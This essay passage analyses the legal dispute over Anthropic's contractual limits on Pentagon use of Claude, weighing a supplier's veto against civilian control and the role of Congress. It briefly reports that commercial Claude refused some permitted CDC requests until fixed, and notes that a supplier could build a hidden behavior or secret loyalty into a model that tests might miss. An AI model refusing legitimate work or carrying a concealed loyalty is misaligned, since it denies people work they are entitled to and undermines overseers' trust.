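The veto Hegseth attributed to Anthropic was much weaker than a PAL code. Judge Lin found that Anthropic's limits on military use were purely contractual. The company had no technical means of enforcing them, so it could not have stopped an officer from using Claude to choose targets in violation of the contract. It also couldn't directly see what the military was doing with Claude. The Pentagon originally argued that Anthropic might have access to the software after delivery, but backed away from this in court.

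The appeals court's majority had a better argument. Anthropic shapes how each new version of Claude behaves through training, and the Pentagon can't keep using an old version forever. In that respect Anthropic resembles a depot that can update a weapon's lock. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a mild form of this problem in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed it.

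But control over training gives a supplier only a crude veto. It can make a model less willing to do certain kinds of things, but without access to the deployed software it can't block a particular operation as it happens. The Pentagon can also test a new version before installing it. Tests might miss a hidden behavior, but that is true of every supplier's models, and a company that accepts "any lawful use" could still build in a secret loyalty. The government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

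### The dispute over a company's veto

The case against a supplier's veto is that nobody elected the supplier. Joel Thayer, a lawyer at the conservative America First Policy Institute, said in a statement published by the institute that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but can't expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations." Voters can remove a president who fights a war badly, but not a company's chief executive. Another company might use the same power for worse reasons, such as pleasing a foreign customer or demanding more money in the middle of a war.

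Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the Pentagon's justification, pointed to a specific incident in which, he said, an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael wrote that the incident raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Even so, a commander can reasonably worry that a supplier might object during an operation.

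On the other side, a supplier is one of the few candidates that the president doesn't appoint. It also knows its model's weaknesses better than its customers do. Anthropic stated its limits in advance, and the Pentagon could have rejected them and bought from someone else. "Any lawful use" is a less firm limit than it sounds, because much of what restrains autonomous weapons in the United States is Pentagon policy, which the executive branch can rewrite. A contract term might be the only limit that the people giving the orders didn't write.

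The two sides mean different things by civilian control. Thayer means that elected leaders should control the armed forces, even when others think those leaders are wrong. Anthropic's defenders care more about what restrains the leaders, a problem PALs never addressed. Thayer is right about the moment of use, because a company that could switch off weapons during a battle would hold a power that belongs to the government. But a company that declines in advance to sell a product for a purpose it can't reliably serve takes no decision away from the president, who can still order the operation with other tools.

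Congress could settle much of this by writing the limits into law. Elected representatives would then have chosen the limits, which would define what "lawful" means in the Pentagon's contracts and apply to every supplier. Without such a law, a supplier's limits restrain the government only while no competitor offers a good enough model without those limits.
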